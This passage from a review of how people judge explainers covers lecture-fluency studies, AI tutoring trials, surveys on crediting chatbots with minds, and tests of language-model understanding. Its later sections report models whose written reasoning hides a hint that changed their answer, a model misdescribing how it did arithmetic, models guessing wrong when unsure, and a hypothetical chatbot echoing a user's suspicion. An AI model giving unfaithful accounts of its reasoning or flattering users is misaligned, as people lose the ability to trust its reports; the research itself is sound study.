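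The fluent instructor got clearly higher ratings, but test scores did not consistently differ. Students were not more confident overall after the fluent lecture. But in the experiment with a day's delay, students who based their confidence on the instructor were more likely to be overconfident if they had seen the fluent version. Toftness, Carpenter and colleagues used a 31-minute lecture in *Instructor fluency leads to higher confidence in learning, but not better learning*, and found that fluency raised students' confidence overall but again did not improve what they learned.

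Because the two versions contained the same information, we would expect equal scores unless the halting delivery distracted people. Students would be right to say that the fluent instructor was better at speaking, but wrong to treat delivery as evidence of how much they will learn or, as many rating forms encourage, of how well prepared the instructor is. As with jargon, though, delivery may be a more useful sign outside the experiment, since people often hesitate when they are unsure of the facts.

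In *The Doctor Fox Lecture* (1973), Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly hired an actor who knew nothing about the subject to lecture on mathematical game theory and the education of physicians. They introduced him as Dr Myron Fox, an authority on applying mathematics to human behaviour. His talk was lively and mixed jokes, invented words, contradictions and remarks that did not follow from one another. The 55 people who saw it, live or on film, were mostly psychiatrists, psychologists, social workers and educators. Most of their questionnaire answers were favourable.

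The experiment is weak evidence that an impostor can fool experts, though people often cite it as proof. It included no real lecture for comparison and did not test learning. The questionnaire asked mainly about things an actor does well, such as holding people's interest and stimulating their thinking. The audience were not experts in game theory.

In *The Doctor Fox Research (1973) Rerevisited* (2014), Eyal Peer and Elisha Babad showed the original film to new groups of students. These students also rated it favourably, but when Peer and Babad asked directly whether they had learned anything, most said they had not. Listeners can therefore enjoy a lecture without thinking it informative, and a questionnaire that measures only enjoyment will make them look more gullible than they are. Neither team settled whether listeners thought Dr Fox understood game theory, because those who learned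 nothing could have blamed themselves rather than him.

Later experimenters varied a lecturer's expressiveness and the amount of content separately. In a 1982 review of these experiments, Philip Abrami, Les Leventhal and Raymond Perry found that expressiveness had a large effect on ratings and a small one on learning, while content affected learning much more than it affected ratings.

### Feeling that one has learned

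Students can also misjudge a teaching method. Deslauriers et al. (2019) randomly divided students in an introductory physics course at Harvard into two groups. For one class, one group heard a polished lecture while the other tried to solve the same problems in small teams before the teacher explained the solutions. The groups swapped methods for the next topic. About 150 students took part over two semesters.

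Students scored about half a standard deviation higher on a test after the active class than after the lecture, but their feeling of having learned was more than half a standard deviation lower. This feeling was measured by averaging several ratings. According to The Hechinger Report's *College students often don't know when they're learning*, one of these was whether the instructor taught effectively, so students gave the explainer less credit when they learned more.

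Deslauriers (2020), in *Are students learning as much as they think they are?*, suggests that students took their struggle with the problems as a sign that they were learning badly, while the smooth lecture kept them from noticing what they could not do. This resembles the illusion of explanatory depth, which fades when people have to produce an explanation themselves. But *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* reports that students also felt they had learned from the active classes, though less than from the lectures. The lecturers were experienced and highly rated, so the result may not apply to dull lectures.

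A similar trial gave a different result. In *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School* (Boedeker, Schlingmann and colleagues, 2024), 146 second-year medical students learned about high blood pressure one day and heart tracings the next, one topic through a lecture and the other through a session with short team discussions. After the active session, students scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on the test and rated their own learning 0.56 standard deviations higher. The team discussions lasted only a minute or two, compared with about five minutes at Harvard, and these students had already done a lot of teamwork in their first year. Either difference could have made the session feel less difficult.

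Students' feeling of learning matched their test scores less closely than these averages suggest. Among students with below-average grades the previous year, the active session raised test scores by about 0.48 standard deviations and the feeling of learning by about 0.64. Among the stronger students, it raised the feeling of learning by 0.48 but test scores by only 0.05, an increase that could easily be due to chance.

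Other comparisons also found mismatches between learners' ratings and their test results. *Dependence of learning outcomes in flipped and lecture classrooms on review questions* describes a randomised trial in which some students attended lectures and others were in a "flipped" class, where students typically study the material beforehand and use class time to work on it. Exam results were equal, but students in the flipped class thought they had learned more. Students in the lecture class believed that their scores were lower, although they could look up the class average at any time. In *Using an ACTIVE teaching format versus a standard lecture format*, hospital doctors in training scored 11 percentage points higher after active sessions but did not think they had learned more. Allen and Baughman (2016), in *Active Learning in Research Methods Classes Is Associated with Higher Knowledge*,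 found that an active statistics workshop improved students' knowledge and confidence but not their evaluations of it. Only 39 students completed the questionnaire.

So the feeling of learning is not always misleading. It seems to depend on how hard the session felt and what students were comparing it with, and these only sometimes correspond to learning. *Improving Metacognition in the Classroom*, a review of ways to help students judge their own learning, groups the useful ones under the label "wait-generate-validate". A student might wait a while after a lecture, try to reproduce the main points unaided, and then check them. The Harvard students gave their ratings immediately, before they had taken the test and seen what they could do.

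### Advice from the best performers

A listener who distrusts style might look for someone who is good at the task. In the keyboard stories, participants expected the characters who understood to be good at computer problems and good to consult about them. David Levari, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson tested whether people who are good at a task also give good advice about it in *Tips From the Top* (2022), a series of studies with 8,693 participants. Some people played a game, such as finding words in a grid of letters, and wrote advice for later players. New participants then read one person's advice and played the game themselves.

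Advice from the best performers helped no more than advice from anyone else. Yet the people who received it thought it had helped them more, though nobody had told them how well their adviser had played. The best performers had written more advice, and readers apparently assumed that more advice was better advice. Longer explanations also got higher ratings in Weisberg and colleagues' experiments.

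Better players did write more, so readers were responding to a real sign of skill. But their advice was no more useful. Someone who finds words quickly may not know how they do it, and a long list of tips is hard to use while a clock is running. The results show that a listener can correctly detect competence and still gain nothing from the explanation. They may not apply to diagnosing damp walls, where a surveyor who keeps getting the diagnosis right probably can say what to look for.

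### Tutoring by AI systems

Trials of AI tutors also compare students' ratings with what they learn. Greg Kestin and Kelly Miller, who had worked on the physics experiment with Deslauriers, ran one at Harvard with three colleagues and published it in 2025 as *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*. Each of 194 physics students studied one topic at home with a tutor built on OpenAI's GPT-4 and another in an active-learning class. The typical gain on a test was more than twice as large with the tutor, and students felt more engaged and motivated.

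Ratings and learning agreed in this study, but the students rated their own experience, not what the tutor knew. The researchers had also given the tutor worked solutions, so its explanations could be accurate even if GPT-4 could not solve the problems. The students' success is therefore not good evidence about what the tutor would have told them on another topic.

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) found a worse match between ratings and learning in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*. Nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey practised mathematics with their usual books and notes, with a GPT-4 chatbot much like ChatGPT, or with a version that had teachers' guidance built in and gave hints instead of answers. They all then took an exam without help.

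| Compared with books and notes | Practice score | Exam score | What students thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower | Did not think they had learned less |
| Tutor that gave hints | 127% higher | About the same | Thought they had done better on the exam |

Both groups overestimated how much they had learned, probably because the practice had gone so well. Many students with the ordinary chatbot had asked it for the answers. This differs from believing a bad explanation, because even a correct solution can teach little to someone who copies it. A student might have been right that the chatbot understood algebra and still have learned less by relying on it.

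The two trials differed in the students' age, the subject and the design of the tutor, so they cannot show which difference made the ratings more accurate. Both used a model that is now several generations old. Newer models make fewer mistakes in school mathematics, but students could still ask them for answers.

### Whether experienced judges do better

Students are novices, and someone who knows the subject or has watched many teachers might judge better. Carrell and West cite research by Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren in which school principals' evaluations were the best predictor of pupils' achievement. But principals see a teacher's results over several years as well as the teaching, and knowing those results may explain some of their success.

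In *Do We Know a Successful Teacher When We See One?* (2011), Michael Strong, John Gargani and Özge Hacifazlioğlu showed judges videos of teachers whose pupils had made either large or small gains on tests. The judges largely agreed about who was good, but they were poor at identifying the teachers whose pupils had gained most, and experienced educators did no better than other people. A few items on an observation form, all about how the teacher instructed the class, did predict pupils' gains. The judges had seen useful evidence but gave it too little weight in their overall impressions.

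## Surveys and experiments on crediting AI systems with understanding

A homeowner with a damp wall can now describe it to an AI chatbot and get a diagnosis in seconds. Most chatbots run on large language models, which are programs that learn to produce text from vast amounts of existing text. People judge these systems partly by their answers and partly by what they have heard about them. Researchers have studied both influences, but they have mostly asked people about "mental capacities" such as knowing, reasoning and feeling, so their results are only indirect evidence of how people credit AI systems with understanding.

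### More thinking than feeling

Stone (2025), in *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, collected ratings from 529 people. They placed ChatGPT above infants, animals and robots but below adults for thinking, and below everything except robots for experience.

*The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) found a similar gap among 410 US adults in the summer of 2024. On a scale from 1 to 100, participants gave ChatGPT an average of 59 for capacities related to intelligence, including knowing, reasoning and planning, and 12 for capacities related to experience, such as fear and happiness.

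People credit ChatGPT with a fair amount of thinking and very little feeling, but this doesn't show whether they would credit it with understanding why a wall is damp. An infant cannot explain anything, so a system could rank well above infants and still be a poor explainer.

In an earlier survey by Colombatto and Fleming, published in 2024, about two-thirds of participants allowed some possibility that ChatGPT is conscious. When Colombatto and colleagues asked again about a year later, 57% did. These figures are mainly background here, because someone can think that a chatbot understands plumbing without thinking that it is conscious.

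Ratings also don't show how seriously people mean them. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, points out that people often attribute mental states playfully, as readers do with characters in a novel. A user who says the chatbot "thinks it's condensation" might take back "thinks" if asked whether they meant it.

### Three videos about the same technology

What people have heard about a system can change how they rate it. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2026), Chen, Kim and colleagues randomly divided 470 US adults with little knowledge of AI into four groups. One group watched no video, and the other three each watched a different video less than five minutes long. The first video presented language models as machines and explained how they generate text by repeatedly predicting the next word. The second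 presented them as tools, describing what people use them for and giving tips on phrasing requests. The third presented them as companions, and its narrator compared talking to a language model with talking to a close friend.

Participants then rated how capable current language models are of 40 things, from 1 ("not at all capable") to 7 ("highly capable").

| Average rating | Companion video | Other three groups |
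|---|---|---|
| All 40 capacities | 2.76 | 2.40 |
| Cognitive capacities | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional capacities | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological capacities | 1.14 | 1.12 |
| How human-like the models are | 2.62 | 2.15 |

The companion video raised every rating except the physiological one. The machine and tool videos did not reliably change people's beliefs about mental capacities, so learning that a model works by predicting words did not reliably lower participants' ratings of those capacities. Watching any of the videos made people more confident in their ratings.

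The items closest to understanding-why were "knowing things", "reasoning about things" and "having intelligence". One item used the word "understanding", but it was about "understanding how others are feeling". The companion video's narrator said that large quantities of data allow the models to "effectively understand the world and people". Participants may have believed the narrator because he or she seemed well informed, which is often sensible. That cannot fully explain the effect, which remained when the researchers left out the five capacities the video mentioned.

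Stone also tried to change people's ratings with news stories that used either human-like or computational metaphors, but found no effect. Perhaps a metaphor in a news story is easier to ignore than a narrator's direct claims. The companion effect is unlikely to be due to chance, since Chen and colleagues found it again nine months later with 604 new participants.

### When the message changes and the system does not

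The experiment shows that what people attribute to an AI system depends partly on how someone else has described it. All four groups were rating the same technology, so if they used the scale in the same way, they cannot all have been right. The experiment does not show which group was closest to the truth, because the companion video may have made people overrate the models or corrected a tendency to underrate them.

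This would do little harm if every system came with the same description, because people could still rank better systems above worse ones. But suppose people would normally rate a reliable chatbot half a point above an unreliable one. If only the unreliable one had companion-style advertising, and the advertising raised ratings as much as the video did, the difference would disappear. The false-alarm rate would rise while the hit rate stayed the same. Chen and colleagues asked about language models in general, so we don't know whether a message about one product would have as large an effect when people can compare it with another.

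Participants who watched the tool video credited the models with less of a mind than those who watched the companion video did, but trusted the models' outputs more (4.77 against 4.31). People also trust calculators without thinking that they understand arithmetic. So a company that wants customers to believe its chatbot might not choose the companion message.

### Who takes the advice

In their second experiment, Chen and colleagues also measured reliance. Each participant answered eight factual questions, such as whether people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, after reading answers from a fictitious AI system called Theta. The researchers made half of Theta's answers wrong and, independently of that, put a contradiction in half.

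Participants gave the same answer as Theta about 75% of the time, and the choice of video made no reliable difference overall. They agreed with Theta 80% of the time when it was wrong and 71% when it was right, a difference that could be due to chance. They were better at noticing contradictions than errors. Contradictions reduced agreement from 85% to 62%, and to 57% among those who had watched the machine video. Noticing them did not make participants more accurate, because contradictory answers in this experiment were right as often as the others. Contradictions are probably a more useful warning in ordinary use.

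Participants who credited language models with more cognitive capacities agreed with Theta more often. Each extra point on the scale was associated with about 18% higher odds of agreeing, or roughly three percentage points for a typical participant. There was no such link for emotional capacities. If crediting a system with cognitive capacities causes people to rely on it, the half-point increase from the companion video would raise agreement by only one or two percentage points. The observed difference was about that size, which is far too small for the experiment to detect reliably. The lack of an overall effect is therefore only weak evidence that these attributions don't affect reliance.

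Colombatto and colleagues found a clearer link. Their participants said which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, saw what they believed was ChatGPT's choice, and could then change their own. The advice came from people in an earlier study and was right 62% of the time, about as often as the participants themselves.

When the advice conflicted with their own answer, participants switched 58% of the time. Those who rated ChatGPT's intelligence higher switched more often, while those who credited it with more experience switched somewhat less often. But intelligence ratings were not detectably related to the advice's accuracy, even among participants who rated ChatGPT after receiving the advice. Participants' final answers were no more accurate than their first ones.

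The participants had little chance to do better because they saw answers without explanations and had to rely mostly on ChatGPT's reputation. The real ChatGPT might well have answered questions about populations more accurately than the people whose answers the researchers used. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence about how reputation affects deference than about how well people judge explanations.

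It also shows why surveys about consciousness are a poor substitute for surveys about understanding. Participants who thought ChatGPT more likely to be conscious said they trusted it more in general but did not take more of its advice.

### Experience with AI, and differences between people

*Brief exposure increases mind perception to ChatGPT* (2023), by Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone, found that people attributed more of a mind to the chatbot after using it briefly. Colombatto and colleagues note that as few as three answers were enough. The size of the increase depended on people's general tendency to see human qualities in things. Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone return to both exposure and this tendency in *Attributing Mind to Large Language Models* (2026).

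Experience can also lower people's opinions of language models. In the second experiment by Chen and colleagues, some participants rated the models before they saw Theta's answers and others afterwards. Ratings of cognitive capacities averaged 5.83 before and 5.41 afterwards among those who had watched the companion video, and 5.33 and 4.79 among those who had watched the tool video. There was no reliable drop across the video groups as a whole. Still, it is encouraging that these two groups thought less of language models after reading answers that often contradicted themselves, although people have much less to notice when a false answer contains no contradiction.

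People's ratings of AI systems do not seem to follow the systems' capability closely over time. Ratings of cognitive capacities fell from 5.58 in November 2024 to 5.22 in August 2025, while the models improved. The researchers screened the two groups differently, which may account for some of the fall. All these ratings predate today's much stronger systems, so current attitudes could be quite different.

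People may also disagree about what counts as a sign of a mind. *AI models as consciousness attributors* describes an earlier survey about what makes a chatbot's responses seem conscious. Apparent knowledge mattered less than emotional language and remarks in which the chatbot seemed to reflect on its own thinking. The same feature made some participants more likely to see consciousness and others less likely. If judgements of understanding vary in the same way, two people could read the same conversation and disagree about whether to consult the chatbot again.

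Shevlin cites an international survey of more than 3,000 people, about a third of whom had at some point believed that their chatbot was conscious. Adaptive behaviour, such as gradual changes in tone and unprompted questions, seemed to influence them most. Shevlin argues that such human-like behaviour is largely a deliberate design choice. A company can add it without making the system's explanations more accurate, so, like jargon, it is an unreliable sign of accuracy.

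### Reasoning on display

Many AI systems now work through a problem step by step in a long text before they answer. Engineers call this chain-of-thought reasoning, and it often makes the final answer more accurate. Users may see the full text, a summary, or just a label such as "planning" or "evaluating". A homeowner asking about a stain might read that the system first considered groundwater, then noticed that the stain is near a cold corner, and settled on condensation.

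Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, argue that displayed reasoning invites people to credit the system with understanding. The steps look like those of a careful person thinking aloud, although they may not match the process that produced the answer. The paper reports no new experiment. The researchers describe some of the evidence for their concern as anecdotal and do not claim that displayed reasoning always increases deference.

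They also deny that seeming human is enough to make people defer, since we know that other people think but would not ask most of them to calculate a drug dose. On their account, displayed reasoning makes a system seem like the kind of thing that could take over a judgement, and people defer if they also see it as an authority that is likely to do better than they would. AI systems can seem especially authoritative because people associate machines with precision and objectivity, and now also see them reason in a familiar way.

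This kind of authority can replace a person's own judgement instead of just adding to the evidence. Lack and colleagues take this idea from Linda Zagzebski and illustrate it with a study in which an AI system's explanations conflicted with known medical facts. Some participants concluded that "the model must know something I don't".

The experiments on advice fit part of this account. The companion video made language models seem more human-like, but it did not reliably increase reliance, and it produced less trust than the tool video. In both sets of experiments, people relied more on a system if they credited it with cognitive capacities, but not if they credited it with feelings. However, neither team measured perceived authority or varied whether people saw reasoning. Lack and colleagues also claim that people must see a system as a thinking thing before they can defer to it on complex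 judgements. The trust that followed the tool video casts some doubt on this, since people might rely on a system just because they have heard that it works.

Lack and colleagues also worry that people will generalise too far. A system that detects pneumonia well on chest scans may be poor at recognising rarer diseases, but a user who thinks it understands medicine may expect it to be good at both. Wilkenfeld and colleagues' participants made the same inference about the people in the keyboard stories. This inference is often reasonable with people, because human skills tend to rest on abilities that are useful for many tasks, but Lack and colleagues doubt that it is equally safe with AI.

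Some papers start from the premise that language models reproduce patterns of language without understanding what it means. Others reject this. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) treats it as a mistake to think either that the models understand nothing or that they think like humans. It credits current models with substantial functional understanding in limited domains.

The warning about displayed reasoning holds no matter who is right. Even if a system understands damp, its visible steps help a homeowner choose a source only if those steps look better when the answer is right than when it is wrong. Sometimes they will, because a step may mention something the homeowner can check, such as whether the stain is near a cold corner, but a label with only the word "evaluating" gives them nothing to check.

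### Attributions that earn their keep

Some philosophers and computer scientists think that crediting AI systems with mental states can be justified even if nobody settles whether the systems really have them. Van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023) defend this view in *Large Language Models* using pragmatism, which judges ideas by their usefulness. They begin with a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle, in which a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers questions in Chinese by following rules in books. People outside think that someone in the room understands Chinese, but nobody does.

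Van Dijk and colleagues reply that the people outside would notice no difference if a Chinese speaker took the man's place. We never observe another person's understanding directly, so we attribute it based on behaviour. We do this because it helps us predict what people will do without knowing what is happening in their brains. If a woman is running towards a bus stop, we assume she wants to catch the bus and can guess that she will wave to the driver.

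The same habit can help with a chatbot, because a user who thinks "it has confused my outside wall with an inside one" knows what to type next. It is less useful for some other machines. Engineers landing a rover on Mars, for example, do better with physics. Van Dijk and colleagues add that they are explaining when it makes sense to think of language models in this way, not telling people to do so.

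*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) defends everyday practice more directly, arguing that the way people ordinarily talk gives us some reason to credit language models with undemanding states such as knowledge and belief, unless contrary evidence turns up. It recommends more caution about consciousness. Shevlin similarly suggests that the models may deserve limited attributions of belief, made in degrees rather than as a yes or no.

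In the video experiment, a few minutes of narration shifted people's ratings by about half a point. Their broad picture of these systems was stable, since participants on average rated cognitive capacities far above emotional ones whichever video they saw. The experiment therefore does not clearly undermine appeals to everyday practice. But if people see only a slight difference between two chatbots, a half-point shift could decide which one they consult.

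The pragmatist standard suits the homeowner well, because they need an attribution to give them a correct prediction. But an attribution can be good for one prediction and bad for another. Crediting a chatbot with understanding may correctly lead the homeowner to expect that it will make sense of a badly worded question and give a relevant reply, but it may not help them predict whether the reply is true. In the experiment on country populations, attributions of intelligence failed to predict whether replies were true. By the pragmatist's standard, then, people can be justified in treating a chatbot as if it understands when they talk to it, and still have no good reason to choose it as an explainer.

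None of these researchers told participants how deeply an AI system could explain something and then asked them whether they would consult it. Researchers could do this by replacing the people in the keyboard stories with chatbots. If ratings of understanding again predicted better than ratings of knowledge whether participants would consult a chatbot on related problems, people would be treating explanatory depth in a machine much as they treat it in a person. Researchers would also have to test the chatbots on those problems to find out whether people should do so.

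## Tests of whether AI systems that explain well are also competent and accurate

A surveyor who can clearly explain how damp gets into a wall can usually predict what would happen if the owner fitted a fan or moved a wardrobe. People mostly learn to explain damp by dealing with it, so a person's good explanation is evidence of other abilities. Much of the text language models learn from is explanation, so a model might explain damp well and still be bad at the rest of a surveyor's job.

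### A table and an equation

*Machine understanding* (Huili Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two views of what a machine needs in order to understand something. On the model-based view, it needs the right things inside it, such as a representation of how one quantity depends on another. On the ability-based view, it needs to be able to do the right things, such as make predictions or answer "what if?" questions.

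Either view can include further requirements about history or experience. Suppose an AI therapist has treated a patient called Alex, but would be in exactly the same internal state if it had instead treated a similar patient, Alex B. Someone who thinks it understands Alex but not Alex B. is adding a requirement about history. When a mother tells her 13-year-old daughter, "You don't know what love is," she is adding a requirement about experience, since the girl could easily define the word.

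A person choosing an explainer needs to know mainly what a system can do. What is inside it matters to them if it indicates how the system will do on questions that nobody has tried yet. The researchers illustrate this with two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP has a table of real measurements and gets 83% of the answers right on a test. EQUATION uses Newton's formula

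d = ½gt²,

where d is the distance, t is the time and g is the acceleration due to gravity. It gets only 76% right on the same test, because the formula ignores air resistance.

Someone who equates understanding with test performance would say that LOOK-UP understands falling objects better, while someone who looks inside the programs would choose EQUATION, because it represents how distance depends on time. A listener can often choose which program to consult without settling this dispute. If the table has entries for 2 and 3 seconds and the listener asks about 2.5, LOOK-UP has no answer. EQUATION gives ½ × 9.8 × 2.5², or about 31 metres, so the listener should consult EQUATION even though its test score is lower.

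EQUATION is the better source overall if more than about 8% of a listener's questions are new, meaning that they are not in the table. This assumes that every question on the test was in the table and that EQUATION does equally well on new questions. If a share u of the questions are new, LOOK-UP answers 83(1 − u)% of all the listener's questions correctly and EQUATION answers 76%. A listener who only asks about times in the table is still better off using the table.

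EQUATION can also go wrong on new questions. For example, its answer for a feather would be far too large. Huili Chen and colleagues ask whether its success justifies saying it understands falling objects in general, or only something narrower, such as medium-sized objects falling in a vacuum. More tests can narrow this down, but people usually credit a system with abilities beyond those anyone has tested.

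Researchers can sometimes look inside a real system for evidence. Huili Chen and colleagues describe a model trained on taxi routes that predicted routes well, although the street map implicit in its predictions contained impossible streets. Its good record would have been a poor guide to how it would handle a closed road. Ordinary users cannot inspect a system this way, and the methods can be unreliable even for researchers. Users may also not know which system they are judging. Many AI products send different questions to different models, so the model that explained one thing well may not be the one that answers the next question.

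### What a high score shows

Exams for people rely on the same inference from a sample of answers to a wider ability. Law students who do well on the bar exam, which they must pass to practise, have usually learned to handle cases that were not on it. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, scored in the top 10% on the exam. Huili Chen and colleagues warn against concluding from this that it had a lawyer's understanding, because it had no experience of legal work and may not have had the general ability that the exam detects in people. Without that ability, trust based on the score could be misplaced. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) adds that a model may have seen some of a test's questions during training, so a right answer may show only that it remembered the question.

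The best current AI systems are extremely capable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, and the model has helped solve long-standing open problems. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, ranks two newer systems above it, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on an index that combines nine tests of professional work, coding, science and knowledge. On many subjects, these systems know far more than the people who consult them. But a user still needs to know whether a good explanation on one question means that the answer to the next will be right.

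### Defining a concept and using it

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) compares how well models define concepts with how well they use them. The title refers to Potemkin villages, which were façades with nothing behind them.

They begin by explaining why short exams work for people. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will define it wrongly and write haikus that are wrong in the same way, so one question about the definition is enough to reveal the mistake. The researchers call a set of questions a keystone if people can answer all of them correctly only by understanding the concept correctly, and if no question in the set is unnecessary.

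More formally, an interpretation of a concept is a function that labels every relevant statement or example as valid or invalid. Let H be the set of interpretations that people might have and L the set that language models might have. A keystone rules out every incorrect interpretation in H, but it may not rule out every incorrect one in L. If L contains misinterpretations that no person would have, a model can pass the exam and still misuse the concept. The researchers say the exam is valid for models if L and H are the same, although it would be enough for H to include everything in L.

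They then asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers gave it three kinds of task that used the concept.

| Task | Published failure rate | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
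| Say whether an example fits the concept | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Produce an example that meets set conditions | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit an example so that it fits, or no longer fits | 0.40 | 40% |

The first published rate is twice the share of wrong answers because the researchers scaled it so that 1 means no better than guessing. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that this makes the failures look worse than they were. This is fair for the first task, but the reply also halves the rates for the other two, which the researchers had not doubled. The published standard errors support the unhalved rates. Each model produced 32 examples, and a 40% failure rate on a sample of that size has a standard error of about 0.09, as reported.

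A more serious objection is that the researchers did not give the same tasks to people. They argue from examples that a person who understood the concepts would not make these mistakes, which is convincing in some cases. For example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, then completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme, and afterwards correctly judged that the word did not rhyme.

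Other tasks are harder, such as identifying psychological biases in posts from an online forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Someone who can define the sunk cost fallacy (continuing with something because of what one has already spent on it) could easily disagree with an expert about whether a messy story shows it. Many people can also define a Shakespearean sonnet but can't write one. The results therefore show that these models' definitions were a poor guide to their other abilities, but not how much worse a guide they were than a person's definitions would be.

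Mancoridis and colleagues simulated a stricter exam, in which a model had to define a concept and also classify several examples correctly. Models that passed did only modestly better on ten further questions. But this is a demanding test if success means getting all ten right. A model that answers each question correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others, would succeed only 35% of the time.

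The researchers also tested whether models' answers were consistent. A model produced an example meant either to fit a concept or not to fit it, then judged in a separate conversation whether the example fit. GPT-4o's answers were inconsistent about 32% of the time, compared with less than 2% for o3-mini, a newer reasoning model. DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, was also highly consistent, but it got 39% of the production tasks and 52% of the editing tasks wrong. Asking a chatbot to check its own example is therefore a weak test, because its answers can be consistent but wrong.

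In a further test, models wrote new questions about a concept, answered them and graded the answers. Their grades were wrong or inconsistent about 31% of the time on average, and about 33% for o3-mini. Mancoridis and colleagues treat every such case as a sign of misunderstanding. In one case, Claude correctly answered that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, but did not accept this answer when grading it. A user who asked only the question about cousins would have got the right answer.

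All these models are far weaker than today's best, which probably fail much less often, though the problem may remain. *PotARCin* (2026), which builds on the work of Mancoridis and colleagues, cites research from the same year on puzzles that require finding an abstract rule. Some models reached the right answer through unintended shortcuts, and others found a plausible rule but then failed to apply it.

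### How a system explains its own answer

A chatbot can give an excellent explanation of why a wall is damp even if its account of how it reached that diagnosis is false.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced the internal steps by which Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of steps estimated the answer while another worked out its last digit, and the model combined the results to get 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. That is a good explanation of why the sum is 95, but it does not describe what the model did.

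A mismatch like this matters more when the real reason for an answer is a bad one. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), another Anthropic team gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a particular answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, the team checked whether the model mentioned the hint in its written reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. In the other cases, a reader would have seen an argument for the answer but no sign that the hint had prompted it.

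Suppose a homeowner tells a chatbot that a neighbour suspects groundwater, and the chatbot replies with a page of physics supporting that explanation. If the chatbot would have agreed with whatever the neighbour suspected, its answer adds no evidence to the neighbour's opinion, just as the thousand followers in Goldman's example add none to their guru's. The homeowner may still think that two sources have independently reached the same conclusion, but can avoid this mistake by not mentioning the neighbour's suspicion when asking.

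Researchers also study whether the displayed reasoning is correct, which is easier to check than whether it is faithful to the process behind the answer. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) cites earlier work in which models' final answers were correct about 16 percentage points more often than their reasoning. In its own tests, this gap was smaller for the largest and best models, so people learning from those models' reasoning are less likely to find a right answer supported by a bad argument. Correct reasoning can still be unfaithful, since Claude's account of its addition was correct as arithmetic but did not describe the process it had used.

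### Whether a system admits that it does not know

Leading systems differ greatly in how often they guess when they do not know the answer. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced a test of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Their employer, Artificial Analysis, has since removed questions that had become too easy and added new ones.

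The company measures guessing by what it calls the hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines this as

incorrect answers / (incorrect answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

The rate excludes questions the model answers correctly. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives October rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

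Although its rate is 59%, GPT-6.2 Astra probably answers between 12% and 20% of all the questions incorrectly, and its accuracy is second only to Claude Fable 5.2's. The company also publishes a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. The remaining figures for four other models can be calculated from this score, apart from small rounding errors.

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Partial or no answer | Hallucination rate | Correct, as a share of correct and incorrect answers |
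|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% | 87% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% | 79% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 93% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% | 96% |

The last column, like a predictive value, shows how likely an answer is to be right when a model gives one. Gemini 4 Argon answers the fewest questions correctly of the four, but its answers are the safest to accept. Claude Fable 5.2 answers the most correctly, and someone who can easily check its answers should probably consult it first. For someone who can't check, these figures favour Gemini 4 Carbon over Claude Fable 5.2 if a wrong answer does more than about three times as much harm as a right answer does good. A wrong drug dose would easily pass that threshold, unlike a wrong answer in a pub quiz.

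A model can also be candid about what it doesn't know without being competent. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a hallucination rate of only 8%, and a program that never answered a question would have a rate of 0%.

Models may guess partly because of how people have tested them. Artificial Analysis (2025) points out that most tests reward right answers but don't penalize wrong ones, so a model that always guesses will score higher than one that sometimes declines to answer. When the company first ran its own test in 2025, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. The four models in the table now give right answers several times as often as wrong ones.

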